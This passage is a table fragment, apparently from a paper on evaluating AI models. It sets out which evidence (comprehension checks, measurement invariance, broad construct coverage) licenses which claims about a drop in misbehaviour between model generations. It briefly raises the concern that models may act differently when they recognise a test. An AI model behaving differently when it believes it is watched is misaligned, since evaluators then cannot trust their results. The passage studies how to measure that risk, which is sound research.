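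| Comprehension checks and realistic rewrites for both generations | The fall is not just a result of misreading the scenarios or of the cues that the rewrites removed. |
| Scalar or partial invariance, with anchors whose stability rests on independent evidence | The newer generation stands higher on the trait that these items measure, by an estimated amount on the θ scale. |
| Broad coverage of the construct, and evidence from real use that recognising a test hardly changes behaviour in either generation | The disposition to misbehave fell by this much, within the stated uncertainty. |
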